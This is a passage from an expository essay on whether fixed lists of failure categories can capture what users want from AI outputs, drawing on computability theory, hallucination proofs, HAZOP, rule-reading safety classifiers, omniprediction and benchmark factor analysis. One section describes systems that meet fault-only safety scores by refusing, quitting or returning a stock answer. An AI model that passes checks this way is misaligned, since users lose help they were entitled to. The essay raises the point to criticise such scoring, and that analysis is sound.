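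Another argument does exclude it. Any two different texts of 100 tokens differ at some position, so a criterion like "the 57th token must be *walnut*" separates them. A list that expresses every such criterion must give each text a different profile, which again requires 1,561 categories. Almost no user has a criterion like this, so the case against a real list needs two outputs with the same profile and a plausible user who would accept only one of them. The dull paragraph and the funny parody are such a pair for Llama Guard 3.

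Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe a higher-stakes pair of AI agents, which are systems that act for a user by, for example, moving money or deleting records. Developers often score an agent's safety by whether it refuses malicious requests and complies with harmless ones. Suppose two agents carry out the same harmless request, one with a tool limited to a single folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. Both get full marks, although a user who gave permission only for the folder would object to the second. A score based only on refusal and the type of request cannot distinguish them.

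### Avoiding faults and succeeding

Many lists contain only faults, and an empty answer has very few of them. Similarly, a refusal had none on the first MLCommons test. Someone could add "is empty" to the list, but a model could then avoid that fault by returning a single harmless word.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use a stock answer of this sort to guarantee good behaviour. They assume a *judge*, a program that approves or rejects an output for a given input. A filter lets approved outputs through and replaces the rest with a stock answer that the judge approves. If the model and the judge always finish running, the judge approves everything that leaves the system. They acknowledge that the stock answer may make the system less accurate. If the judge checks only for listed faults, a system with a hopeless model can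 pass every time without helping anyone.

For this reason, a safety score means little without a measure of usefulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents became substantially safer, with only a small loss of helpfulness, when their instructions explicitly allowed them to quit. The small loss matters because an agent that quit every task immediately would presumably be even safer. Under Li and Zhao's definition of safe action, an agent must accomplish what the user intended, stay within the authority the user granted and not follow instructions planted by an attacker, so refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure.

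Computer scientists have long made a similar distinction between a program's *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, and its *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, a server might have to handle requests in the order they arrive, which is a safety property. A server that never handles any request satisfies it, but violates the liveness property that every request eventually gets a response. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the distinction to AI. It describes safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep agents out of unsafe states, as concerned with safety properties.

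Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of runs. It is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

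They proved that every property *P* is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains all runs that never reach a point from which *P* is impossible. The liveness property contains all runs in *P*, plus all runs that do reach such a point. Only the runs in *P* belong to both sets. The second set is a liveness property because any finite beginning of a run either can still continue into *P* or has already made *P* impossible, and in both cases it has a continuation in the set.

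The analogy with faults and success fails for finished texts. If a parody can have at most 100 tokens and contains no joke by the hundredth, no later token can repair it. "Contains a joke within 100 tokens" is therefore a safety property in the formal sense, just like "contains no insult". Faults and success differ more clearly while the model is still writing, because a good joke can follow a dull opening but later text can't remove a slur. Even then, some faults can be repaired, since the next sentence can reveal that a false statement was a character's mistake.

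The theorem also does not provide a fixed list of bad things for all tasks, since the safety part depends on *P*. Other splits are possible too. Alpern and Schneider proved that, if a program has at least two possible states, every property is the overlap of two liveness properties.

### Criteria that no program can check

Even if a list can express a criterion, somebody still has to work out the category profiles. Suppose a user asks a model for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and one category is "the program fails to sort some list". That category alone expresses the criterion, but no algorithm can apply it correctly to every program a model might write.

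This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as whether it sorts lists correctly. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general method can always decide from a program's code whether it has the property. For any program *A*, we can write a new program that first runs *A*, ignores the result and then sorts its list correctly. The new program sorts lists if and only if *A* eventually stops. A perfect checker for sorting programs could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

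Rice added that "special methods for particular functions" would still exist, and programmers can prove that many sorting programs are correct. The theorem also depends on programs having no maximum length. Only finitely many programs have 100 tokens or fewer, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists for them, just as a complete list of categories exists for short texts. But no method can produce the right table for every length.

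Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to AI systems themselves. Even with a judge that can assess any single output, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI program would satisfy the judge on every input. If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, someone could in principle test every input, but a model that accepts prompts of 100 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that such a check covers only one fixed system, so a system that modifies itself could need a new check after every change. These difficulties concern guarantees about all of a system's behaviour, whereas a user can assess one answer by running the judge once.

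Conversely, a criterion can be easy to check and still be inexpressible. One example is the requirement that a text have exactly 150 words, which can be checked with a word processor. None of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories concerns length, so harmless texts of 150 and 151 words have the same profile.

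## Categories whose meaning depends on the task

A finite list can cover every task if one of its categories refers to the standard set by the task itself. For example, the category "the output is not what the user wanted" covers a dull Hemingway parody, which would otherwise be a counterexample, as well as a wrong sum and a summary that omits the one clause the user asked about.

At least twelve of Tembine's 34 formulas already contain a slot of this kind, such as a "true" answer or an "intended" meaning. His formula for delusion, for example, applies when a model gives its own output a much higher probability than the true answer. If we put a funny parody in the slot for the true answer, the formula counts a model as delusional when it gives the dull paragraph about the bookcase a much higher probability than the parody.

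The formulas allow "true" to mean either factually true or true by the standard of the task. Tembine probably meant factually true, since his examples include a fluent audio clip claiming that mango leaves cure malaria. With that meaning, the list misses the bad parody. But if the task decides what counts as true, the list also covers the stylistic and emotional tasks that he gives as examples of what lies outside it.

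The slot for the true answer is also too small, because it holds only one text. Hundreds of parodies might make the same user laugh. If the model writes one of them and the slot contains another, the formula can classify the output as a delusion even though nothing has gone wrong. For tasks like this, the slot must hold the set of all outputs the user would accept.

### One category for everything

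In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination entirely relative to the task. They represent the task as a *ground-truth function* *f*, which gives exactly one correct output *f*(*s*) for each input *s*. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if it ever returns anything else. *f* can be any *computable* function, meaning that some program can work out *f*(*s*) for every input in a finite time. It might label statements true or false, add binary numbers or put films in order. They chose this definition to avoid having to define correctness in the real world.

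The single category of hallucination covers every task that consists of reproducing some *f*. An output is acceptable exactly when it is not a hallucination, so a list with only this category has expressive coverage. It also has guarantee coverage, because the hallucination rate is the failure rate. But "hallucination" then means far more than making things up, since it includes a true answer that *f* words differently.

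Xu and colleagues then prove that every computable model hallucinates with respect to some *f*. They use a *diagonal argument*, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number the inputs the same way. They then define *f* so that its output for input 0 differs from model 0's, its output for input 1 differs from model 1's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. Here is an example with three models.

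| | Capital of France? | Seven times eight? | Opposite of hot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **Paris** | 56 | Cold |
| Model 1 | Paris | **56** | Cold |
| Model 2 | Paris | 56 | **Cold** |
| "Correct" output under *f* | Lyon | 57 | Warm |

All three models answer every question correctly by ordinary standards, yet all three hallucinate with respect to this *f*.

More training does not help, because the numbering includes every stage of every model's training. Xu and colleagues also show that *f* can be chosen so that every model in the list is wrong about infinitely many inputs. If *f* gives input *i* an output that differs from those of all the models up to number *i*, each model is wrong about every input from its own number onwards. This argument requires a program that can list the models, and no program can list all the computable ones. To cover them all, Xu and colleagues apply the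 argument to one model at a time, so *f* depends on the model.

### What the diagonal argument leaves open

Because *f* is computable, some program reproduces it perfectly. The paper's definitions count any program that returns an output for every input as a trained language model, so each of these tasks has a model that never fails. The theorem shows only that no single model can do all of them. The earlier argument about two fault-free parodies has the same limit, since which user is disappointed depends on the model.

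The *f* that defeats a particular model also need not be a function anyone wants. Xu and colleagues give a more natural-looking example, in which a model is given the order of some strings and must then predict which of two new strings comes first. The proof defines the order of the new strings as the opposite of the model's answer. The earlier strings don't determine that order, so a person who saw them would also have to guess.

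Xu and colleagues' experiments don't illustrate their theorem well. They asked five models, the newest from April 2024, to list every string of a given length made from the letters *a* and *b*. The best models managed strings of six letters, but none succeeded with seven in three attempts, although that list has only 128 strings and a few lines of code can produce it. Xu and colleagues point out that such lists grow exponentially with the length of the strings, so a model with limited running time must eventually fail. That is true for very long strings, but it doesn't explain why the models failed on a list of 128.

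Another difficulty is the assumption that each input has one correct output. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) objects that many sentences can express the same meaning, and that "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. Xu also notes that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and a model could in principle learn every one.

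The diagonal argument still works when a task allows many correct outputs. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give each input a non-empty set of acceptable outputs and prove that these sets can be chosen so that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves a similar result with very large sets. On the input chosen to make a given model fail, every output is correct except the one the model is most likely to give.

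A user with that criterion would accept almost anything, including gibberish, but would reject the answer the model is most likely to give. Real users don't choose their standards this way. If a user would laugh at any of a thousand parodies, the diagonal argument is no reason to think a model couldn't write one of them.

A model that fails on infinitely many inputs can also fail very rarely. Suppose the first prompt on an endless list has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A model that fails on every prompt after the twentieth fails on infinitely many prompts, but less than once in a million uses. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can always bring the probability of failure as close to zero as desired. Their proof uses a program that memorises an acceptable answer to each short prompt and returns an empty text for any other. The amount of data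 it needs grows exponentially with the length of the prompts, and they don't suggest building it.

This program cannot determine which answers are acceptable, so a person must set that standard and supply an acceptable answer to every prompt the program is to handle. Each set of acceptable outputs depends only on the text of the prompt, so the same set applies to two users who type the same sentence about Hemingway, even if they want different parodies.

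Letting a model decline to answer changes the problem again. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) counts only definite wrong answers as hallucinations, so a system that always abstains has none. This leaves the question of how many inputs a system can answer without ever being wrong. Mathematicians can prove some statements of arithmetic from the usual axioms, refute others and do neither for the rest. Imamura shows that no program that always stops can answer yes to all the provable statements and no to all the refutable ones, even if any answer is allowed for the rest. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a method that is always right exists, but Xu and colleagues list this as a hallucination-prone problem because the method can take an enormous amount of time. Imamura stresses that such results concern the worst case and do not estimate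 how often deployed models are wrong.

### Older lists that leave nothing out

Engineers had complete lists of failures long before language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as a departure from correct service, and correct service as whatever carries out the system's function. The content can be wrong, as in the dull paragraph about the bookcase, or the timing can be wrong, or both. If both are wrong, the system has either halted or not, and they call the second case an *erratic* failure. These four classes cover every failure because they divide up all the ways of departing from correct service.

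The taxonomy deliberately defines failure by the system's function, not its written specification. A service can meet the specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was at fault. People may notice this only afterward, from the consequences, and may disagree about whether a failure occurred. The taxonomy calls a failure *inconsistent* when it looks different to different users, some of whom may see nothing wrong. A savage parody sent to both of the Hemingway users would be an inconsistent failure.

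The other list comes from the chemical and other process industries. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team of specialists searches a design for possible deviations from what its designers intended. The current standard is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The team divides the system into parts, states the intended properties of each part, and applies a short list of *guide words* to each property. The method also works for procedures, such as sounding a train's horn in a yard, one of the standard's examples. The seven basic guide words might give the following deviations for the Hemingway parody.

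| Guide word | Meaning in the standard | A possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intent is completely negated | There is no joke |
| More | Quantitative increase | 600 words instead of 150 |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | 40 words instead of 150 |
| As well as | Qualitative increase | An explanation of the jokes follows the parody |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease | The style is right, but there is no bookcase |
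| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | The text makes the reader sad |
| Other than | Complete substitution | The model returns assembly instructions |

Almost any deviation fits the category "other than". If the user wants an affectionate tone, a savage, bored or pompous tone is "other than" the intended one. The team can miss a deviation only by leaving out the property it affects, in this case tone. According to IEC, a comprehensive study therefore needs properties that cover every aspect of the intent. IEC also warns that a study's value depends on how completely and accurately the design is described, including the intent.

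### Somebody has to fill the slot

These lists cover everything because their categories leave a slot for the correctness criterion instead of stating it. The small example in the previous section had six possible outputs and 64 possible criteria, of which two fixed categories could express eight. The single category "not acceptable to this user" can express all 64. But to apply it, someone has to know which of the 64 the user has in mind, and this takes six yes-or-no answers, one for each output, that the category doesn't provide.

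The philosopher Peter Geach argued in his article *Good and Evil* (1956) that what "good" requires depends on the noun it goes with. Suppose one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. But nobody could find out that something is a good car by combining one person's discovery that it is good with another's that it is a car. If Geach is right, "not good" can't be a fixed category, because a text that is good as a safety leaflet may be terrible as a parody.

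His point also suggests that users don't have to define the criterion from scratch. Anyone who knows what a bread knife is for knows roughly what a good one is like, and the word "summary" already rules out a text longer than the original. Much of a criterion is therefore public knowledge that a model can learn. But the noun leaves a lot undecided. Both Hemingway users asked for a parody, and they would disagree about which parodies were good.

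A defender of such lists could reply that they were never meant to supply the standard. IEC describes the guide words as a way to stimulate the team's imagination and focus its discussion. A list can help people discover a criterion even if the list contains no part of it. "Less" makes someone ask "less than what?", and the user may then realise that 40 words would be too few. "As well as" may bring out an objection to explained jokes the user had never thought to mention.

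The reply works less well for audits and comparisons, which were the main reason for fixing a list in advance. If one company reports content failures in 2% of outputs and another reports 4%, the figures mean little unless both companies used the same tasks and filled the slots in the same way. A category such as "gives instructions for making nerve gas" doesn't have this problem.

### Classifiers that read their rules

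Some safety classifiers now take their rules as input. A classifier like Llama Guard 3 learns its categories in training, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a policy that a developer supplies along with the text to be judged. A bank and a games company can then use the same classifier with different rules, and each can change its rules without training a new classifier.

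*DynaGuard* (2025) presents a family of classifiers that work in this way and compares them with five existing ones. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score of all the models tested, 79.7, and still averaged 78.4 when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Even the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 77.4 and beat all five existing classifiers. The flexibility evidently did not reduce accuracy much, though the scores also show that a classifier can be given the right rules and still apply them wrongly.

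*SingGuard* (2026) warns that a classifier given a new policy in its prompt may still rely on the category names it has memorised. To prevent this, the developers trained their classifier on the same content under different policies, relabelling it for each policy. They also varied the order of the rules and the titles of the categories, and added rules from outside the original taxonomy. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a similar method for AI agents, with training examples in which either the rules or the agent's actions change. Its classifiers have to identify every rule that an agent has broken, which is more useful to a developer than a single verdict of "unsafe".

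The rules also have to be specific. *MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about "coordinating pricing to ensure market stability". A broad rule such as "Promote Fair Competition" may not catch it, but a rule about price-fixing between competitors would. The paper's system searches a large stock of rules for the ones that fit each request. Experts wrote some of these rules in advance, as a tree with four levels from general to specific. The system adds others when it corrects an unsafe response.

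Shan and colleagues tested this on requests about education, finance and management in which the danger was only implicit. In one, a student who admires Harry Potter's scar asks which medicines in the school lab would make getting one less painful. The system reduced the average rate of unsafe responses across 14 models from 57.8% to 4.4%. The test requests involved scenarios and risk factors that were not used to build its rules, so it was not just reusing old cases. However, it stores each new rule without a separate check, so a mistake in judging one response can become part of the standard for judging later ones.

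A policy can contain any criterion a developer can write down, but the written criterion may still leave much to be decided. For example, the rule "Reject any parody that isn't funny" is clear, but a classifier applying it still has to decide what the particular user would find funny.

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in the same direction with the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five broad values and dropped much of its detailed advice on style. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, but within them it wants models to serve what people value, and it treats people's instructions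 as usually the best evidence of what they value. The firm rules work like fixed categories, since they don't depend on what a user wants. For nearly everything else, the model has to work out the standard from the request and its context. For example, if a user asks in one sentence for a Hemingway parody about a bookcase, the model must either ask whether it is meant for a retirement card or guess.

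## When a few measurements are enough for many objectives

People can want different things and still need the same information. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and two people are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For both, carrying it is a loss of 1. For the first person, getting wet is a loss of 5, so the expected loss without an umbrella is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and they should carry it. The second person minds the rain less, and getting wet is a loss of only 2. Their expected loss without an umbrella is 0.6, so they should leave it at home.

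If carrying the umbrella means a loss of *c* and getting wet means a loss of *w*, the umbrella is worth carrying whenever 0.3*w* is greater than *c*. The forecast of 0.3 is enough to make this decision for any *c* and *w*, so the forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's losses. The same holds for any decision that depends on a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, because the expected loss of an action is *p* times its loss if the event happens, plus (1 − *p*) times its loss if it doesn't.

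One number may not be enough when the outcome can take more than two values. Suppose one bakery sells 0, 0 and 9 cakes on three typical days, and another sells 3, 3 and 3. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the mean, which is 3 for both bakeries. But the forecast with the smallest absolute error is the median, which is 0 for the first bakery and 3 for the second. For the first bakery, a forecast of 3 is off by 4 cakes on average, while a forecast of 0 is off by 3. Someone who knows only the mean can't tell the two bakeries apart, so they can't choose the best forecast for absolute error.

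### Counting the numbers that a family of objectives needs

In *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024) call a set of averages *sufficient* for a family of losses if it determines a nearly optimal action for every loss in the family. This resembles the condition for expressive coverage, because if two situations have the same averages, the same action has to be good enough in both.

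Their example is a shop that sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price *c* that changes daily. Each extra unit costs *c* and brings in $1 if there is enough demand, so the shop should stock up to the level that demand exceeds with probability *c*. That level is the 60th percentile of demand when *c* is 40 cents and the 10th percentile when *c* is 90 cents. A shop that must be ready for any wholesale price needs every percentile, which is the whole distribution of demand.

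The shop needs fewer numbers if it can accept approximate answers. Suppose demand runs from 0 to 1 and the shop can tolerate an error of *ε* in its expected loss. About 1/*ε* numbers are then enough for all losses that change gradually with demand. If the losses are also convex, as the shop's are, about (1/*ε*)^(2/3) numbers are enough. For *ε* = 0.001, this means roughly 100 numbers instead of 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

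*Elicitation complexity* is a related count. A loss *elicits* a quantity if, for every distribution, reporting the quantity's true value is the only way to minimise the expected loss. For example, squared error elicits the mean. Expectiles, which Tembine uses to score risks, are defined as minimisers of an expected loss, so that loss elicits them.

No loss elicits the variance. An outcome that is always 0 has variance 0, and so does one that is always 1. If some loss elicited the variance, 0 would be the best report in both cases. It would then also be the best report when a fair coin toss decides between the two outcomes, since the expected loss of any report would be the average of its losses in the two cases, but the variance of the coin toss is 1/4.

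The variance has no loss function that elicits it, but we can calculate it from two numbers that do. These are the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. The elicitation complexity of a quantity is the smallest number of such intermediate values needed to calculate it. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the idea. Frongillo and Kash (2015) generalised it in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* and proved that the variance needs two numbers. They also discuss expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. It has no loss function of its own either, but two numbers are enough.

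These counts are meaningful only if the intermediate values are restricted. Frongillo and Kash point out that without a restriction, a single real number can encode an entire distribution, so every quantity would have complexity 1. An infinitely precise score that identifies a text works the same way. Even with a restriction, an objective needs at most *n* − 1 measurements if the outcome has *n* possible values, because *n* − 1 probabilities describe its distribution completely. That limit is one for whether it rains and about 10⁴⁷⁰ for a text of 100 tokens.

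### One predictor for many losses

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are correct, but in practice someone has to estimate them from data. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) asked what an estimate can guarantee to people with different losses. In one of their examples, a model estimates the probability that a patient has an infectious disease. One person might use the estimate to decide whether the patient can go for a walk, and another to decide whether the patient can work in a nursing home, where a mistake is much more serious.

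Developers train a predictor *f* that turns a person's features *x* into a probability, without knowing which losses people will care about. Once somebody chooses a loss *ℓ*, a simple rule *k*ₗ converts the probability into an action, much as if the probability were correct. This step needs no further data. The predictor is an *omnipredictor* for a family of losses and a class *C* of comparison models if, for every loss in the family,

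E[*ℓ*(*y*, *k*ₗ(*f*(*x*)))] ≤ min over *c* in *C* of E[*ℓ*(*y*, *c*(*x*))] + *ε*,

where *y* is the true outcome. Choosing the best model in *C* for one's own loss would therefore reduce the expected loss by at most *ε*.

An ordinary model trained for one loss may be no use for another. Suppose the true probability is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two measurements. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, it is best to act when the probability exceeds 1/2, and the boundary is the line *x*₂ = *x*₁. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/5 and the boundary is *x*₂ = 4*x*₁. The lines have different slopes, so changing the cut-off of the first classifier can't produce the second, but a good estimate of the probability is enough to draw both.

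The 2021 method is based on *calibration*, which means that among all the people with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% have the disease. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because predicting the overall average for everyone also meets it. *Multicalibration*, which comes from research on fairness, is stricter. In the version used here, no model in *C* may correlate noticeably with the outcome among people with the same prediction. If one does, it contains information that the predictor missed, and the algorithm splits the group further.

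Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that meet mild smoothness conditions. They also showed that this can fail for nonconvex losses. Their training method needs a procedure that can find a model somewhat better than guessing whenever *C* contains a reasonably good one.

An omnipredictor's guarantee is relative to the models in *C*. If every model in *C* is wrong half the time, the omnipredictor may be too. Guarantee coverage is different because it requires a low failure rate, not just one close to that of the best model in *C*.

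### What later work adds

Researchers have since found ways to train omnipredictors with less data. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so methods that rely on it use more data than they need. Their algorithm avoids this and always gives the same prediction for the same input. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) explains that this consistency matters because predictions that involve chance are harder to audit and reproduce.

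The predictor can also be very simple. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers losses that change gradually with the score, like the one used in logistic regression. For a yes-or-no outcome, a single weighted sum of the features is enough to match the best linear model for every such loss, whereas an earlier method used about 1/*ε*² separate models. With *K* possible outcomes and *d* features, the worst case requires the smaller of *d* and *K* − 1 weighted sums.

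The data requirements can grow much faster. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, give a method for *k* outcomes that needs about (1/*ε*)ᵏ⁺¹ examples. With *ε* = 0.1, this is about 1,000 examples for two outcomes and 100 billion for ten. They cite a proof by other researchers that methods based on calibration, including theirs, cannot avoid exponential growth in *k*. This growth may not be necessary in general, since Bateni and colleagues need only about 1/*ε*² examples for any fixed number of outcomes when the features have a special structure.

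A family of losses can also be too large for any forecaster to do well on all of them. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) study a forecaster who predicts a yes-or-no event in each of *T* rounds and learns the result after each one. They allow any bounded loss that rewards honest probabilities. Every forecaster then does worse than one of two simple formulas, by at least *T*/12 on average, for some sequence of events and some loss. In the proof, they choose the loss after the events have happened and make it jump at exactly the probability that suits one of the formulas. The diagonal argument also fits the objective to what it has to defeat.

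Excluding such losses makes the problem manageable. For *mixable* losses, which include squared error, Liu and colleagues give a forecaster whose extra loss grows only like the cube root of *T*. Over a million rounds, the cube root is 100, while *T*/12 is more than 83,000. (The bound also contains constant and logarithmic factors.)

### Whether language tasks share an outcome

All these results require the objectives to concern the same predicted outcome. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) promise good predictions for "any downstream task and loss", but by "task" they mean a group of cases, such as patients in a certain age range. A doctor and an actuary may care about different patients and different kinds of error, but both want to know whether the same medical event will happen. The framework also requires people to specify all the possible losses, groups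 and comparison models in advance.

Some uses of language models meet this condition. Suppose a model gives a well-calibrated probability that each of its factual claims is false. A tax adviser might delete every claim with a probability above 1%, while someone writing a pub quiz might accept probabilities up to 10%. A novelist could ignore the numbers. The same measurement serves all three, which is a good reason to have a fixed category for falsehood and to report a probability instead of a yes or no.

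The two people who asked for a Hemingway parody don't share an outcome in this way, because each cares about their own reaction. If we chose "this user accepts the text" as the outcome, one probability for each draft would be enough for many decisions, such as whether to send the draft or ask a question first. But this outcome is a task-dependent category, and its probability for a savage parody may be 0.9 for one user and 0.1 for the other.

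We could instead treat the user's criterion as the unknown outcome. The earlier example with six possible outputs had 64 possible criteria, so 63 probabilities would determine every objective that depends on the criterion and the output. If only the chance that the user accepts the output mattered, six probabilities would be enough, one for each output. For texts of 100 tokens, even that approach would require about 10⁴⁷⁰ probabilities. A model might estimate any one of them when needed, using what it knows about the user, but there are too many to measure in advance.

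Throughout their initial training, language models predict one outcome, the next token. Predicting it well evidently helps with a very wide range of tasks. But the models learn to predict what people write, and a user may want something that people rarely write.

### Languages for writing objectives

Another way to serve many objectives is to fix a language and let people write their objectives in it. In reinforcement learning, the usual language is the Markov reward, which scores each step without regard to earlier ones. Abel and colleagues give a task that no Markov reward can express. It has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and sets a switch up or down in each, and the user wants one switch up and the other down but doesn't mind which.

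Let *U*₁ and *D*₁ be the total reward the robot collects in the first room for "up" and "down", and let *U*₂ and *D*₂ be the totals for the second. Both acceptable behaviours must earn the highest possible total, *M*, so *U*₁ + *D*₂ = *M* and *D*₁ + *U*₂ = *M*. Adding these and rearranging gives

(*U*₁ + *U*₂) + (*D*₁ + *D*₂) = 2*M*.

Neither bracket can be more than *M*, so both must equal *M*. The robot therefore earns just as much by setting both switches up or both down. (Weighted sums failed in a similar way for the user who wanted exactly one kind of exaggeration.)

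If the robot can remember the last switch, a reward of 1 whenever the two positions differ expresses the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues' limits apply to rewards that depend on the same states as the environment. The limits therefore come from what the reward may refer to, and a list of categories that leaves out the length of a text is limited in the same way.

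Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method to decide whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and to construct one if it does. The method assumes that rewards can take any value. A version of the problem in which rewards can take only finitely many values, as on a grading scale, is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves it in general. They also tested random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed with any reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike.

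Richer languages for specifying objectives also have gaps. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of these languages in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They treated an objective as a ranking of *policies* (rules for choosing actions) and checked, for every pair of languages, whether one can express all the rankings that the other can.

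Five of the languages can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. Linear temporal logic describes a whole run with words like "always" and "eventually", and each formula is either true or false of a run. In an environment without chance, it therefore can't rank three fixed policies strictly from best to worst. Rewards averaged over an endless run can do this, but they ignore anything that makes a difference only near the beginning. Another language applies a function to the expected total reward, so it can express "succeed at least half the time, and anything more is no better". Giving each run a score can't express this, because a policy that succeeds more often would always rank higher.

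More expressive languages exist, but people have to specify a lot to use them. One uses an arbitrary function to combine several expected rewards, and its full power may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and ten actions, this is 100,000 rewards. The most expressive option is to write down the ranking of all the policies, but then the person has to do all the work. The 1,561 binary digits that could express every criterion for a short text had the same drawback.

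Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 languages is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They support the comparison of expressiveness with proofs for all 289 ordered pairs. Their claim about optimisation is a judgement, and they say they did not assess the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation.

### A few dimensions in benchmark scores

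Even if no short list can define every task, a few numbers might predict how well a model will do. To test this, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They look for a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible, called the *first principal component*. *Factor analysis* is similar but allows for variation specific to each benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal components treat all variation as shared, including measurement error, so the percentages of variation explained by the two methods are not strictly comparable.

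The newest such study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses scores taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Its main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning or effort setting. The first component explains 79.4% of the variation. Reconstructing the scores on all 12 benchmarks from this component alone would give a typical error of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but often not two similar models.

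Other studies also find one dominant dimension. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explains 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. It explains almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which uses three dimensions for its predictions.

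The result depends on which tests are included. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models cognitive tasks that researchers also use with people, and the first component explained only 39% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a coding benchmark barely correlated (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. The number of dimensions also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu's rule kept one, whereas *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applied a more permissive rule to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight.

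The leading factor partly reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in this factor. The factor is still useful for prediction because newer models are better at most things, but it is less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, focusing on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work. These four did not form a factor of their own, but with linear methods, which were the most accurate, three factors predicted their scores better than one. Using three reduced mean squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. Tree-based methods did better with a single factor. The test does not show whether the benchmarks measure the work they are meant to resemble.

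These findings are good evidence for predictive coverage, at least for tasks similar to the benchmarks. They don't support expressive coverage, because the table has one row per model and no data on individual outputs. Suppose a general score perfectly predicted how often each model writes a successful parody, and a model with a 60% success rate wrote 100 parodies. All 100 would have the same score, so the score couldn't help anyone find the successful ones. It might even correctly predict a 60% success rate for both Hemingway users, although no parody would please both.

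## How many kinds of failure appear in practice

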